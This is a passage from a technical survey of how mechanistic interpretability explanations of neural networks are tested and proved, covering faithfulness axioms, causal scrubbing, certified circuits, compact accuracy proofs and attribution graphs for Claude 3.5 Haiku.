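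The hard part was describing the neurons. In a simple description, each neuron has a list of assignments and activates if any of them satisfies the formula. In a second description, each neuron has a small decision tree, a sequence of yes/no questions with at most four outcomes. The trees can include negative conditions. For example, one neuron activates if a certain assignment satisfies the formula and another assignment does not.

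| ε for each axiom | Step 1 | Step 2, trees | Step 2, simple | Step 3, trees | Step 3, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.309 | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |
| Component equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.309 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Prefix replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.0029 | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |
| Component replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.0029 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |

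The definition uses one ε for all axioms and steps, so the explanation with trees is accurate only to 0.182. That figure comes from a strict test that requires all 34 true/false values to match.

The first step matched on every test formula because Palumbo and colleagues treat "a or b" and "b or a" as the same clause. If they had required the same order, ε would have been 0.849. Even with a perfect match, replacing the first block's activations with reference vectors changes the final answer on up to 4.2% of formulas, so either the activations contain something useful that the list of clauses leaves out, or the reference vectors are slightly wrong.

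The simple version predicts the neurons worse than the tree version does, but it matches the network's final answer better because it is a correct 2-SAT solver. It is correct because the published list of neurons includes each of the 32 assignments under at least one neuron. It therefore disagrees with the network only where the network is wrong, and its end-to-end ε of 0.0029 is just an upper bound on the network's error rate. Any other correct solver would get the same ε, whatever its internal steps. The tree version is not a correct solver. If the only satisfying assignment makes x0 and x2 true and the rest false, none of its 34 conditions holds, so it wrongly outputs "unsatisfiable".

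To show why the prefix axioms matter, Palumbo and colleagues damaged the tree-based explanation by replacing each clause from step 1 with a random one 1% of the time, which affects almost 10% of formulas. The component equivalence scores for steps 2 and 3 did not change, because those tests start from the network's own state. Prefix equivalence rose from 0.182 to 0.212 at step 2 and from 0.0128 to 0.0315 at step 3.

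Errors can also shrink from one step to the next. In the undamaged explanation, the three component scores add up to a worst-case bound of about 0.186, but the measured end-to-end figure is 0.0128. The final step needs only one active neuron, so a mistake about another neuron often doesn't change the result.

The replaceability scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because γ may create states that no formula produces. After step 2, γ sets every active neuron to 2 and all others to 0, and it replaces the rest of the residual stream with an average. On ordinary runs, active neurons do not always reach 2. When Palumbo and colleagues used the 0.5 threshold instead, ε rose from 0.0128 to 0.249 for the trees. The better score reflects how the output layer responds to exaggerated inputs, and the layer may respond differently on ordinary runs.

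One part of the study covers every formula. For each position, the researchers computed the lowest and highest attention scores that any token there could produce, much as interval arithmetic does. They showed that the second half of each clause attends mostly to its own clause, except in the first clause, where the rest of the attention goes to an uninformative opening parenthesis. This result concerns only attention weights and does not bound the network's output.

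### Modular addition

The second case study uses a transformer that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues had concluded that the transformer represents the numbers as sines and cosines and combines them with trigonometric identities. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the evidence for this conclusion resembled the component axioms but did not include the prefix axioms.

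The explanation's intermediate values are continuous, so they almost never equal the network's exactly. Without rounding, both equivalence axioms fail completely (ε = 1). Palumbo and colleagues rounded the first step's values to three decimal places. Rounding the second step's values even to one decimal place left ε at 1, so they instead counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream, in both the network and the explanation. The explanation then satisfied the axioms with an ε of 0.000335, which corresponds to no violations in about 8,900 tests.

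The choice for the second step makes its equivalence test much weaker, because different internal values pass if they lead to the same answer. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the test can show about the network's internal behaviour and that the network does not represent the proposed values exactly.

The probability is also unnecessary here, because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, few enough to test them all. If there were no violations, the claim would hold for every input, though still with this loose notion of equality. The 2-SAT model cannot be tested exhaustively, since ten clauses with ten choices for each of their two literals allow up to 10²⁰ formulas.

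### What carries over from program analysis

Component equivalence has the same form as the soundness condition for an abstract operation, α(f(X)) ⊑ f#(α(X)) for every set X, where f is the network's step and f# is the explanation's step. The practice of checking a long computation one step at a time therefore also applies to mechanistic explanations.

The axioms require equality where abstract interpretation requires only ⊑. A static analyser that cannot determine a sign can report "any sign" and remain sound, but an explanation has to name the right symbol. The decision trees might avoid some of their mismatches by giving the less precise answer "unknown" for some neurons, but the axioms do not allow it.

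Second, "for every set X" becomes "with probability at least 1 − ε". This guarantee weakens with each operation in a chain, whereas soundness is preserved. The measured results apply to a distribution of random formulas, half of which are satisfiable. The tree version has an end-to-end ε of 0.0128, but it is wrong on every formula that only the overlooked assignment satisfies.

Palumbo and colleagues propose an axiom that would guarantee an explanation is right on every input, but they leave it for future work. The axiom requires a compiler that can turn the explanation into a network without changing what the explanation computes, and that network must be identical to the original, including its weights.

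The four axioms also need changes for circuits with branches, because a redundant branch can mask errors in the explanation of the branch it duplicates. Palumbo and colleagues sketch an axiom under which any combination of parts can be replaced, but they have no efficient way to test it. They do not score the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, because Wang and colleagues did not specify how the model combines redundant heads or exactly what information the S-inhibition heads pass on.

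### Causal abstraction

An older standard, causal abstraction, judges an explanation by whether it predicts the effects of interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give a general account in *Causal Abstraction*. The explanation is a small causal model, and the analyst matches each variable in it to a part of the network. The usual test is an interchange intervention. The analyst runs the network on one input but replaces the activations in one variable's part with those from a second input, then makes the same swap in the causal model and compares the two outputs.

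Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The explanation checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow this procedure. Each of the four shapes can take three values, so there are 81 inputs. The network and the explanation agree on every input and every allowed swap, including the 81³ = 531,441 combinations in which both intermediate results come from other inputs. This is a universal claim over a finite domain. For trained language models, researchers usually report accuracy on a sample of swaps, which is a distributional claim.

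Palumbo and colleagues criticize interchange intervention accuracy for comparing only outputs, which does not directly test whether the network's internal values match the explanation's. They also note that causal abstraction has no counterpart to γ, so it cannot express the replaceability axioms directly.

Geiger and colleagues published two months earlier and do not respond to these points, but their theory partly addresses both. Their exact definition compares every variable in the explanation, including intermediate ones, and only the accuracy score is limited to outputs. However, in an interchange analysis they define the translation by matching each internal value to the explanation's value on the same input. On ordinary runs, the translated values therefore match the explanation's values by definition, unless one internal value would need two different translations.

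Abstract interpretation has been described as a special case of causal abstraction, in which the inverse of the abstraction function serves as the concretization function γ. Palumbo and colleagues object that many activations can share one symbol, so the inverse is a set, and running a network on a whole set may be infeasible. But program analysis relies on such sets for its guarantees about every input. A γ that returns one representative activation is easier to compute, but using it tests only one of the many activations that share the symbol.

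### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis about a network by making every swap of activations that the hypothesis implies is harmless. If a component supposedly computes whether a number is above 3, the method can replace its activation on 5 with its activation on 8. If a component supposedly does not matter, the method can use its activation from any input. The algorithm works backward from the output, makes all these swaps in one run, and compares the network's average performance with its normal level. A score of 100% means that the swaps did not reduce average performance.

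Redwood Research applied this method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Hypotheses that specified only some of the steps recovered 88% and 84% of performance, and a more specific hypothesis that combined them recovered 72%. In a two-layer language model, the standard account of how the model continues repeated text recovered only 35%, but with several additions it recovered 86%.

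The average can hide errors that cancel. Suppose the right answer is the exclusive or of two random bits, the network always returns the first bit, and the hypothesis is that it returns the second. The network is wrong half the time. Swapping in inputs with the same second bit changes many individual answers, but the network is still wrong half the time, so the false hypothesis scores 100%. Prefix equivalence would show that the hypothesis is false, because the two bits differ on half of the inputs.

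Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can accept false hypotheses. One of the method's developers later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability within months. The same developer doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples.

| | Four axioms | Interchange intervention accuracy | Causal scrubbing |
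|---|---|---|---|
| Are internal values compared directly? | Yes, through α | No | No |
| Source of replacement activations | γ, applied to the explanation's symbols | Runs on other inputs | Runs on other inputs, chosen using the hypothesis |
| What the output is compared with | The network's normal output | The explanation's output after the same swap | The target behaviour, usually as an average loss |
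| Usual score | Upper bound on the share of inputs that fail | Share of swaps that agree | Share of average performance recovered |

Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the explanation only to choose which inputs to swap. It never intervenes on the explanation to see whether the network responds the same way.

Causal scrubbing, interchange interventions and the four axioms can all fail to detect a wrong account of a network's internal steps. Suppose a network takes two positive numbers, x0 and x1, computes 1/x0 and 1/x1, and checks whether the first is smaller. An explanation that compares x0 and x1 directly gives the same answers, and neither causal scrubbing nor interchange interventions can distinguish it from the correct one. The four axioms can't either if the analyst may choose any α, because α can compute the reciprocal. Palumbo and colleagues show that the axioms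 can distinguish the two if α and γ must be linear, because no straight line matches 1/x at more than two points.

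## Explanations that come with proofs

The scores from the four axioms, interchange interventions and causal scrubbing usually come from a sample of inputs, so the results could still differ on an untested input. Two lines of research replace the sample with a proof. Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit in an image network stays close to the network at every point in a small region. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues use an explanation of a small transformer to prove that the transformer answers at least a stated share of all possible inputs correctly.

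### Verifying a circuit and its network together

Hadad and colleagues call a circuit input-robust if it meets the universal condition described earlier, meaning that its output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's output throughout a set of small regions. Each region contains every image that differs from one chosen image by at most a given radius in each pixel.

A neural network verifier checks one network at a time, but this condition compares two. The siamese encoding combines them into one network by placing a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feeding both the same input, and outputting both sets of logits. The verifier can then check whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than δ.

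The shared input allows a more precise bound on the difference between the outputs. In the network with three hidden units, y = h1 + 10·h2 + 5·h3, suppose the circuit is h1 alone and both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The network's output and the circuit's output then both lie in [0.4, 0.6]. From these two ranges alone, an analyst could conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 0.2. In the combined network, a verifier that tracks how values depend on each other can cancel the h1 in both outputs, leaving 10·h2 + 5·h3. This is 0 throughout the region, so the circuit matches the network exactly. If x2 ranges from 0.85 to 0.95 instead, h2 can reach 0.05, and the circuit passes only if δ is at least 0.5.

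Hadad and colleagues find a circuit by starting from the whole network and trying to remove one component at a time, from the last layers to the first. They compare two versions of this search. The sampled version accepts a removal if the circuit stays within δ on three chosen images, while the certified version accepts it only if the verifier proves that the circuit stays within δ throughout the regions around those images. They then use the verifier to check whether the sampled circuits also stay within δ throughout the regions.

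| Task | Components in the network | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Sampled circuits that held | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

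All the certified circuits held, because the search never removes a component without a proof. They are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, but the sampled searches took about 0.3 seconds or less.

The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage because the sampled search tests only the three original images. Testing some altered versions of them as well might produce more robust circuits with little extra computation, but it still could not provide a guarantee.

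The results also depend on the criterion for a match. For the classifiers, the main experiments compare only the logit of the right label, with a tolerance of 2 or 5, so a circuit could pass and still prefer a different label. Hadad and colleagues tried two other criteria on the digits. They found that 73% of the sampled circuits held when the right label had to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, but only 6% held when every logit had to stay within 4 of the network's.

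Larger regions make the guarantee stronger, but the certified circuits also grow, and a circuit that contains almost the whole network is easy to certify but explains very little. The digit results in the table use a radius of 0.01. At 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held, and the certified ones grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons. For the taxiing network, doubling the radius from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the average circuit size to 7.9 of 8 filters.

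The verifier had 45 seconds for each query. If it ran out of time before finding a proof, the search kept the component. A time-out can therefore make a circuit larger than necessary, but it cannot make the guarantee false.

Each certified circuit's guarantee covers only the regions around its own three images. The experiments produced about a hundred such circuits per network, but no single circuit that explains how the network recognises, for example, a stop sign.

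### Varying the omitted components

An input-robust circuit may depend on the constants that replace its omitted components. Hadad and colleagues therefore also define a circuit as patching-robust if, on a fixed image, its output stays within δ of the network's output for all values that the omitted components take on inputs in a region.

For this check, the circuit half of the siamese network receives the fixed image, while the full-network half receives any image in the region. Extra connections copy the omitted components' activations from the full network into the circuit. The verifier therefore covers every replacement the region can produce, instead of one mean or a few samples.

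Hadad and colleagues found circuits with zero or mean ablation, and between 33% and 63% of them passed, depending on the task and the ablation. These figures exclude checks that timed out, which were 31% of the total for the photographs. The certified circuits all passed and were about the same size as those found by ablation. For the digits they were smaller, with 17 neurons on average compared with 19 or 20, but finding one took about 12 minutes.

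This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the replacement values come from images very similar to the original. If they came from the original image itself, any circuit would reproduce the network's output exactly, even one with no components. In a related experiment, a search removed every component, and the empty circuit still passed. The certificate shows that the omitted components cannot change the output much within the region. Those components may still be essential to the answer, and resample ablation with a very different image could reveal this.

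### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues add two grades to the local and cardinal minimality described earlier. A circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal breaks it, which is the weakest grade. It is subset-minimal if removing any component or group of components breaks it, which is a grade between local and cardinal.

Stronger grades of minimality take more checks. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, while finding a locally minimal circuit can take a number that grows with the square of the size. In the exclusive-or network described earlier, {v2, v4} is subset-minimal but not cardinally minimal, because {v1} does the same job with one node.

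If the standard for circuits is monotonic, a single pass through the components finds a subset-minimal circuit. By the theorem described earlier, requiring both input-robustness and patching-robustness makes the standard monotonic, provided that every mixture of activations arises from some input.

Taken literally, that assumption can hold only if the later layers' activations do not vary over the region. In a layered network, the first layer's activations determine the second layer's, so no input can combine the first layer's activations from one image with different second-layer activations from another. The theorem is correct, but it does not guarantee minimality for ordinary deep networks. The proofs that a circuit is faithful do not depend on the theorem.

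Monotonicity also gives a way to look for the smallest faithful circuit. A set of components is blocking if removing it from the full network breaks faithfulness. Under monotonicity, every faithful circuit contains at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 images of digits, testing groups of up to three neurons, which takes thousands of queries per image. The blocking groups they found give a lower bound on the circuit's size. No circuit was smaller than the bound, and some matched it.

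### Turning an explanation into an accuracy bound

Compact proofs start from a different question. Instead of asking whether a circuit matches the network, Gross and colleagues ask how well the network performs. Their theorems have the form

average of f(label, M(x)) over the distribution D ≥ b

where f scores the network's answer. In their experiments, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D gives every possible input the same probability, so b is a lower bound on accuracy over the whole domain.

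Each proof consists of a program that calculates b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, and the number of operations in that run is a good measure of the proof's length.

Two trivial programs give valid lower bounds on a network's accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network. One always returns 0, which is useless. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. A good bound is therefore not evidence for an explanation by itself. The explanation has to make the proof shorter while keeping the bound high. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard this as a way to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

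For the parts of the network that remain unexplained, Gross and colleagues use pessimal ablation, which replaces a part with whichever values do the most damage. If the network still gives the right answer, it must also do so with the part's actual values, because those are among the values considered. Mean ablation does not support this inference, since the average may be harmless when some actual value is not. Pessimal ablation is an over-approximation and, like interval analysis, may include combinations of values that never occur.

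### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the method on a task they call Max-of-4, in which a model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The model is a transformer with one attention head and no MLP layer, and its matrices contain about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 models from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

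All the models work in much the same way. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The head then copies the most heavily weighted number to the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.014% of inputs.

The researchers wrote 102 proof programs that use this explanation to different degrees. One, the cubic proof, groups the inputs. Since an attention head computes a weighted average, the model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simplified versions of it. A simplified version keeps the largest number and the last number, and fills the other places with those two and at most one other number from the sequence. For (12, 50, 7, 30), the simplified versions include (12, 50, 12, 30) and (7, 50, 7, 30). The program therefore considers combinations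 of three numbers instead of four, and assumes the least favourable order for each.

Sub-cubic proofs consider only pairs of numbers, so they have to make more worst-case assumptions. For example, the last number in the sequence affects the output directly as well as through the attention head. The program assumes the most harmful last number each time instead of calculating this effect for every pair of largest and last numbers. This takes less computation, but the harm it assumes may come from a number that is not in the sequence.

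Such assumptions lose precision the way interval arithmetic does on x − x. Suppose a program must find the smallest value of y + (z − y), where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 0. Minimizing the two terms separately gives 0 + (−10) = −10, because the program uses y = 0 in one term and y = 10 in the other. Gross and colleagues reduce this error with what they call the "mean+diff trick". Before minimizing, they move the second term's average over z, which is 0.5 − y, into the first term. The first term is then always 0.5 and the remainder is at least −0.5, so the bound is 0.

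| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |

The last column counts the numbers a proof has to look up because the explanation does not supply them. For brute force, these are the 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ inputs.

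The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. It leaves roughly 790,000 sequences unproved. The models get nearly all of these right, and those correct but unproved sequences are equivalent to a static analyser's false alarms.

Across all the programs, those that use more of the explanation tend to give worse bounds because they are shorter and discard more detail. Among programs of the same kind, however, the bound tends to be higher for models that fit the explanation more closely. A low bound can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that the proof is very short.

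The programs also work on longer inputs. Max-of-20 has about 10³⁶ possible sequences, and checking them by brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and shows that the models are right on at least 88.4% of the sequences on average. Sampling could give a higher estimate of accuracy, but with a chance of error.

### Why noise makes the bounds vacuous

A bound is vacuous if it gives no useful information, for example if it guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0%. Gross and colleagues traced some of their vacuous bounds to small errors that add up in the worst case.

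In the Max-of-4 models, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. One pattern in the product, which depends on the size of the number that the head attends to, is about 620 times stronger than the next. A program that multiplies the matrices in full can confirm that the rest is negligible. A shorter program simplifies each matrix first, which leaves a small error in each one, and then has to bound the combined effect of these errors. This bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the accuracy bound useless.

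As with the earlier bounds on single edges, a worst-case bound cannot rely on errors cancelling. A thousand independent errors of +0.01 or −0.01 typically add up to about 0.3 in size, but the bound has to be 10. Later layers in a deep network can then magnify the total error.

A better explanation would not necessarily help. If the leftover weights have no structure, there may be no explanation of why they cancel that is shorter than the full calculation. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common in neural networks. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates that assume typical behaviour, but such estimates would not be sound.

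### Testing rival explanations

In 2024, two studies applied compact proofs or similar bounds to networks with ReLU units. Neel Nanda and colleagues' earlier account of modular addition had not explained how the network's ReLU layer works, and a later study of a similar network only listed the layer's result for every input, which compresses nothing. One of the 2024 studies, *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explains that the layer approximates an integral by adding up many terms, which makes it possible to bound the error without trying every input.

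Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare two seemingly inconsistent explanations, one by Chughtai and colleagues and the other by Stander and colleagues, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. The networks combine two permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. There are 120 permutations, so a network has 14,400 possible inputs. Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier explanations had missed. In their explanation, the hidden units represent small sets of vectors that the permutations rearrange, which makes the network treat all input pairs alike.

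Their verifier works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. It bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

The real network must also be right on those pairs. The logic is the same as for a circuit whose margin exceeds its proved error. One run is enough for the second step because the idealised network treats all pairs alike.

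Wu and colleagues require the verifier to give a valid bound even if the explanation is false, so a wrong explanation can make the bound poor but not incorrect. Without this requirement, an explanation could contain a false claim of high accuracy and the verifier would output it as the bound.

The researchers trained 100 networks. For 45 of them, the new explanation led to a bound of at least 95%, and the verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. For about half of the networks, the bound was 0%. The researchers found that many of these networks lacked the structure that the explanation describes. Among the 55 networks that had it, the average bound was 91.7%.

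Stander and colleagues' explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network, but this does not prove it wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to make an informal explanation precise and may have made needlessly pessimistic choices in doing so. They also think the explanation identifies real properties of the networks but leaves too much open to determine the answers.

Here a proof distinguished a partial explanation from a fuller one when causal interventions did not. Stander and colleagues had used such interventions to support their explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction as before.

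### What the two guarantees cover

| | Certified circuit | Compact proof |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every point in small regions around chosen images | Every input in a finite domain, counted together |
| What the proof bounds | The difference between the circuit's output and the network's | The network's accuracy |
| Role of the explanation | The proof is about the circuit | The explanation helps to shorten the proof |
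| What stays open | All inputs outside the regions, and whether the network is right | Whether the network is right on the unproved inputs |

A certified circuit supports a universal claim over a narrow domain. Within that domain, it meets the definition of a sound explanation, with δ setting the range of permitted outputs. But it does not show that the network is accurate, because a circuit could match a network perfectly on an image that both misclassify.

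A compact proof supports a distributional claim over a wide domain, without sampling error. It also contains more information than the number b, because the program determines which groups of inputs it has proved. The network is right on every input in those groups, so a user with different inputs in mind can reweight the groups to get a bound for those inputs. If all of the user's inputs fall in unproved groups, that bound is 0. When b is 100%, as it was for one of Wu and colleagues' networks, the claim is universal.

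Neither guarantee does much to rule out rare behaviour in a large domain. A network could give a dangerous answer to one input in a million and still have a proved accuracy of 95.3%. It could also have certified circuits around a hundred images, none of them near an input that produces the dangerous answer. Ruling out the behaviour would take a proof for every group of inputs in the domain, or certified regions that together cover the whole domain.

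A compact proof also does not establish that the network follows the explanation's internal steps. The program uses the explanation to decide what to calculate, but the theorem is only about the network's answers. A short proof with a high bound is good evidence that the explanation describes something real, though another explanation might lead to an equally good proof.

### Rounding errors

Proofs of this kind usually ignore rounding, as textbook interval arithmetic does. Rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different answers. This matters for compact proofs because their programs multiply some weight matrices together in advance, while the network applies them one after another.

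Gross and colleagues identify two gaps. Rounding may change the calculated bound by up to some amount ε, and it may change the network's accuracy by up to ε′, if some answers are so close that rounding reverses them. For the network as it runs on a computer, the proved accuracy is then

b − ε − ε′

They expect existing techniques to bound both gaps but leave this to future work. Wu and colleagues also ignore rounding. Brute force avoids most of the difficulty because it runs the actual network on every input, although different hardware might round differently.

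For a certified circuit, rounding in the network or in the verifier's calculation could push a difference slightly past δ. Hadad and colleagues let the fixed image vary by 0.00001 per pixel in their patching checks, which keeps the verifier numerically stable but does not bound the rounding error.

A safety margin would solve the problem for either method. If someone proved that rounding changes the difference between two outputs by at most 0.001, an exact proof for δ = 1.999 would guarantee δ = 2 on the computer. An accuracy proof could count an input only if the right answer leads by more than the largest possible rounding error. For networks this small, the necessary margins are probably tiny compared with a tolerance of 2, so rounding leaves a gap in the proofs but is unlikely to make their conclusions wrong.

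### How large the models are

The largest network for which Hadad and colleagues certified circuits, the traffic-sign classifier, has about 273,000 parameters, calculated from its layer sizes. The Max-of-K transformers have roughly 10,000. GPT-2 small, by comparison, has more than 100 million. Two studies from 2026 extend the methods to language models, but only one layer at a time.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate compact proofs, which researchers had previously designed by hand for each task. It uses a crosscoder, a separately trained network that describes the activations at many layers as sums of features from one shared list. The proof follows the error of this description from layer to layer:

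error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from this layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 2 in every layer, an error of 0.1 could grow to more than 100 after ten layers.

Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. The proof is simplest if a single feature determines what each MLP neuron does on each input, and everything else counts as error. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this to 60%, and it still described the activations almost as accurately. The bounds are informative within one MLP layer but still vacuous for the whole model.

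*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies the verifier approach to larger models. It studies two kinds of replacement network that researchers train to make a model's activations readable. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream from a small number of active features, and a transcoder does the same for an MLP layer's output. Much like the siamese encoding, the paper's method joins the original computation and its replacement into one network and bounds the difference between them.

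The bound is meant to hold when someone rewords a sentence with synonyms. For each layer, the method collects activations from a sample of such rewordings and verifies the bound at every point in the space between them. This covers infinitely many activations, but there is no proof that all possible rewordings stay inside that space. The guarantee therefore holds for every activation in the space, but its connection to actual sentences depends on the sample.

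The proofs for GPT-2 show that the autoencoder at layer 1 typically reconstructs each number in the residual stream to within 1. The proved error is much larger in later layers. Attacks designed to find bad cases also found larger errors there, so the increase is not just due to a weakness of the verifier. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with the verifier's bounds as part of the training objective cut the proved error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features on a sentence provably stayed among the strongest when the sentence was reworded. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced by a synonym.

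Ladner and Althoff also verified replacement networks for Llama 3.2 1B. To cover a whole model, they would have to show that every activation leaving one verified block falls inside the set verified for the next. The current sets are too small. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the set would have to be about five times larger, and tight bounds are harder to prove for larger sets.

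## Which published findings are existence claims

Most findings about language models come from experiments on particular prompts, not from proofs, so their scope depends on which prompts, components and models the researchers studied. Researchers often state this scope, but later summaries can make a finding sound broader than it was.

### Attribution graphs

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to individual prompts. Its main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build these graphs and test how well they describe the model.

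The graph describes Haiku indirectly, through a replacement model in which a cross-layer transcoder substitutes for the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues train the transcoder because its features are easier to read than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80% confident.

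To study one prompt, the researchers need a closer match, so they make two adjustments:

- They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. Nobody can interpret these nodes, and nothing in the graph explains where their values come from.
- They freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each position, at their values from the original run. The graph can then show what information moved between positions, but not why the model moved it.

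With these adjustments and frozen normalization factors, the replacement reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. It would do so even if its mechanisms were wrong, because the error nodes correct any difference. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a function near one point. For example, the line 6x − 9 touches the curve x² at x = 3, where both equal 9, but at x = 5 the line gives 21 and the curve 25.

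Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or prompt tokens, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for an example graph of the 18-layer model completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The replacement score is lower because losses compound along a path. If every node got 80% of its input from features or tokens, 64% of the influence would still be traceable two steps back, and 51% three steps back.

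Neither score measures whether the original model uses the same mechanisms. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and the replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers, especially in the size of the changes. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in the original model too, so the comparison doesn't cover effects that depend on changes in attention.

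The graphs did better at predicting which features affect which. Over 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. This is a distributional result, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular edge is correct.

### What the case studies establish

In one case study, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas and on to Austin, as well as a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

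Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs", meaning "concrete evidence that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but add that "we cannot guarantee it". Their evidence supports claims of that scope, but not "Haiku finds a state's capital by first identifying the state", which covers a whole class of prompts. A claim that Haiku uses only this route would conflict even with the Dallas graph, which also includes a direct path.

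The evidence for the existence claim also falls short of proof. An intervention can prove that a mechanism exists only if it leaves the network in a state that some real input produces. Lindsey and colleagues usually suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. A transcoder feature is never negative on an ordinary run, so no prompt produces that setting. Ameisen and colleagues explain that setting features to zero often changes the output too little, and they typically choose the range of layers with the largest effect. Their method also nearly guarantees that the direct effect of one feature on the next matches the graph, so only indirect effects and the final output really test it.

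The experiments show that certain features are active on a real prompt and that changing them changes the output. The Sacramento swap makes the two-step account much more plausible, because the California features come from a real prompt and the new answer is the one the account predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the method's success rate on prompts they chose, and doesn't measure how often any mechanism occurs. They also describe the published cases as "a biased sample" because they selected cases where the method worked.

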